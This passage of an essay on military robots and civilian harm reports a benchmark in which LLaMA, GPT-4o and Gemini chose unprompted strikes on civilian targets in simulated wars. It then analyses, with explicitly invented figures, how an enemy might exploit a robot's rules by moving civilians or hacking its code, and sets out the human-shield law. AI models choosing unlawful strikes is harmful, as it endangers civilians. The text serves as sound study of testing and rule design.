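| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 |

Six nations can take up to 252 actions in 14 turns, so even LLaMA's strikes on civilian targets were only about 1.4% of the possible total, which is still a bad result because the law allows no attacks on civilians. The models also became more destructive as the wars went on, with the average expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

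The ranking of the models is less certain than the table suggests. Only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant. Drinkall accepts that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The models he tested are also no longer the newest. But the results show that a general-purpose model can choose unlawful targets without anyone telling it to.

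Another benchmark, ARMOR 2025, tests 21 commercial models on military rules, including how to interpret rules of engagement. A secondary source, gentic.news, reports that the models did not follow the rules consistently and that the researchers released no scores for individual models.

Drinkall's measures cover only strikes. His list also includes ways of positioning forces without attacking, but these don't affect the scores. A model that parked an air-defence battery in a hospital courtyard and never fired it would therefore have a perfect record. Winfield's experiments come closer to testing presence, because robot A could help only by being in the right place. But robot A never attracted danger to anyone, so the experiments couldn't measure harm caused by a robot's presence.

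### A test for presence

A test of presence decisions could run the robot's software through many simulated scenes and score each choice by its expected deaths. The first scene below uses the figures from the earlier formula, and the other two change the facts. All the numbers are invented.

| Scene | Stay | Move 300 metres | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy has artillery, and the second site has a clear view | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
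| The enemy has only small drones, and a ridge blocks the second site's view | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| The enemy has artillery, and a siren on the roof replaces the robot's warnings | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Each option is best in one of the three scenes. The software's score would be the total number of expected deaths, across all three scenes, beyond those under the best option. A robot that always stays scores 1.11, one that always withdraws scores 0.29 and one that always moves scores 0.20. Software meant to weigh the circumstances therefore has to score below 0.20 to improve on a robot that always moves.

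The test should also change facts that ought not to affect the robot's choice, such as the residents' nationality, and check that the choice stays the same. Drinkall varied the region for a similar reason. Testers should count how often the robot changes course, because Winfield's robot might have looked sensible at any single moment of a run in which it saved nobody. They should also check whether the robot sounds an alarm before it leaves.

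In the final round, an officer playing the enemy should receive the robot's rules and send drones, false reports and civilians wherever he likes.

### When the enemy moves the civilians

Suppose the observation robot has reached the second site and nobody lives nearby. The enemy wants it gone, so he texts the residents of the flats that their building is about to come under fire and that buses are waiting for them beside the robot. If the robot always leaves when civilians are near, the enemy can drive it away with this message, but if it never leaves, 40 people end up standing next to a target.

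The table shows what each side gains or loses, using figures that are also invented. Higher numbers are better. The post is worth 4 to the robot's owner, and the enemy gains 4 if the robot abandons it. The enemy loses 1 by moving the civilians. If the robot stays beside them, the owner loses 5 because of the danger to them, since it cares about them or at least about its legal duties.

| | Robot always leaves when civilians are near | Robot never leaves |
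|---|---|---|
| Enemy leaves the civilians alone | Owner 4, enemy 0 | Owner 4, enemy 0 |
| Enemy moves civilians beside the robot | Owner 0, enemy 3 | Owner −1, enemy −1 |

If the robot always leaves, the enemy gains 3 by moving the civilians, so he will move them. He loses 1 by moving them if the robot never leaves, so he won't, and the owner keeps the post without endangering anyone. On these figures, the robot that never leaves looks better for everyone except the enemy.

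A human commander would have trouble making that policy believable. Once the civilians have arrived, staying is worth −1 to him and leaving is worth 0, so he would be tempted to give in, and the enemy could count on that. Software that ignores civilians will not leave because of them, so the threat to stay is credible, but the robot will also carry it out if the enemy tries the trick anyway.

The enemy might well move civilians close to the robot. Suppose he gains 2 if the robot stays among them, because he can shell it and blame its owner for the deaths. Moving the civilians is then worth 1 to him even if the robot never leaves, so the policy of staying no longer deters him and the civilians are in danger. The risk to civilians would hardly deter an enemy whose drone operators already hunt them.

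The policy also fails when no enemy is involved. People approach robots for their own reasons, as when a cyclist freed a stuck one in Ukraine's Sumy region. If the robot stays where it is when they approach, it endangers them without deterring anyone.

Making the trick less rewarding is safer. If the army has prepared a third site from which the robot can do 80% of its job, the enemy gains only 0.8 by forcing it to move there, less than the 1 he loses by moving the civilians. The robot can then leave whenever civilians arrive, and the enemy still has no good reason to send them. This works only while the army has another site, a safe route to it and a robot that can drive there.

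### Human shields

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians' presence or movements to protect military objectives from attack or "to shield, favour or impede military operations". The word "impede" matters here because the enemy in the example is using civilians to make the robot leave its post, not hiding behind them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes using human shields a war crime in wars between states.

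The ban on using civilians as shields binds the robot's owner too, and it covers decoys. An officer who parks a decoy beside the flats so that the enemy will hesitate to destroy it is using the residents as shields. If he wants the enemy to fire at the decoy, he isn't using them as shields, but he still breaches the duty of constant care and probably the duty to keep military objectives away from civilians.

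Lawyers disagree about how an attacker should count human shields when judging proportionality. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians, which suggests that shields count in full. Yoram Dinstein argues that the test of excessive harm should be relaxed when the defender uses shields, because otherwise the defender would benefit from breaking the law.

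Michael Schmitt has argued that people who volunteer as human shields take a direct part in hostilities and so do not count as civilians in the proportionality calculation. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC accepted this only for people who physically get in the way, for example by blocking a road to stop advancing troops. Under the guidance, people whose presence only makes an attack legally harder to justify keep their protection.

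This dispute is about attackers, and the owner of a parked robot isn't attacking anyone. If the enemy lures the residents to the robot and then shells it, he is both the attacker and the one using shields, and he can hardly argue that harm to people he put there should count for less.

The owner still has to decide how much weight the robot should give the people the enemy sent. The robot should count them in full, even though the enemy is to blame for their being there. Counting them at half would cut the penalty for endangering them in the table from 5 to 2.5. Staying would then be worth 1.5, and the commander would no longer be tempted to give in. But the 40 people, who did nothing except believe a text message, would be in just as much danger. The robot would also discount people who came by themselves, because a camera can't tell them from people the enemy sent.

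### Fixed, case-by-case or unpredictable

A fixed rule is the easiest kind to test and to explain to residents, but also the easiest for an enemy to learn. Even without access to classified rules of engagement, he can send a few people towards a robot and watch what it does. If every robot runs the same software, what he learns about one applies to all of them.

The enemy could learn more from a captured robot, and if he broke into its software, he could use its predictions for his own purposes. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a robot predicted whether a person was about to choose the wrong button and waved its arms to point out the right one. Changing a single line of code made the same robot competitive or aggressive. A similar change could send the observation robot to the site where its presence endangers the most people.

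**A case-by-case rule** weighs the danger each time, so a crude trick may not work. But an enemy who knows the limit can try to push the danger above it. In the earlier figures, two people in a farmhouse near the second site together faced 0.04 expected deaths an hour, and the cap was 0.05. One more person in the farmhouse would raise the total to 0.06, and the robot would have to leave.

The enemy might not have to move anyone. The 0.04 assumes a 20% chance of an attack on the second site. If a radio threat led the owner to raise that to 30%, the total would also be 0.06. Or the enemy could send a drone back and forth so that the robot kept reversing course and stayed on the road between two sites. The owner could make the robot stick to each move for at least 30 minutes, but then the enemy would know where to find it for that long.

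**An unpredictable rule** makes the robot leave only some of the time. If it leaves with probability p, moving the civilians is worth 4p − 1 to the enemy on average, so he gains only if p is above 1/4. A robot that left one time in five would make moving them unprofitable, but it would also stay beside civilians four times in five, including those whom no enemy had sent. If the enemy also gains 2 whenever the robot stays among the civilians, moving them is worth 1 + 2p on average. This is positive for every p, so randomness can't deter him.

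If the robot decided at random whether to protect people, it would also be hard to describe that as constant care. The commander could not tell the residents what the robot would do, and investigators could not easily determine whether a bad outcome came from a poor choice or from chance.

Randomness does less harm when it affects only where the robot goes. Suppose the robot always leaves when the danger to civilians passes the limit, but picks at random among three prepared sites where the danger is within the limit. An enemy who placed a gun or gathered a crowd at one of them would guess right only a third of the time. The army could tell the residents that the robot will sound an alarm and leave, but keep the list of sites secret.
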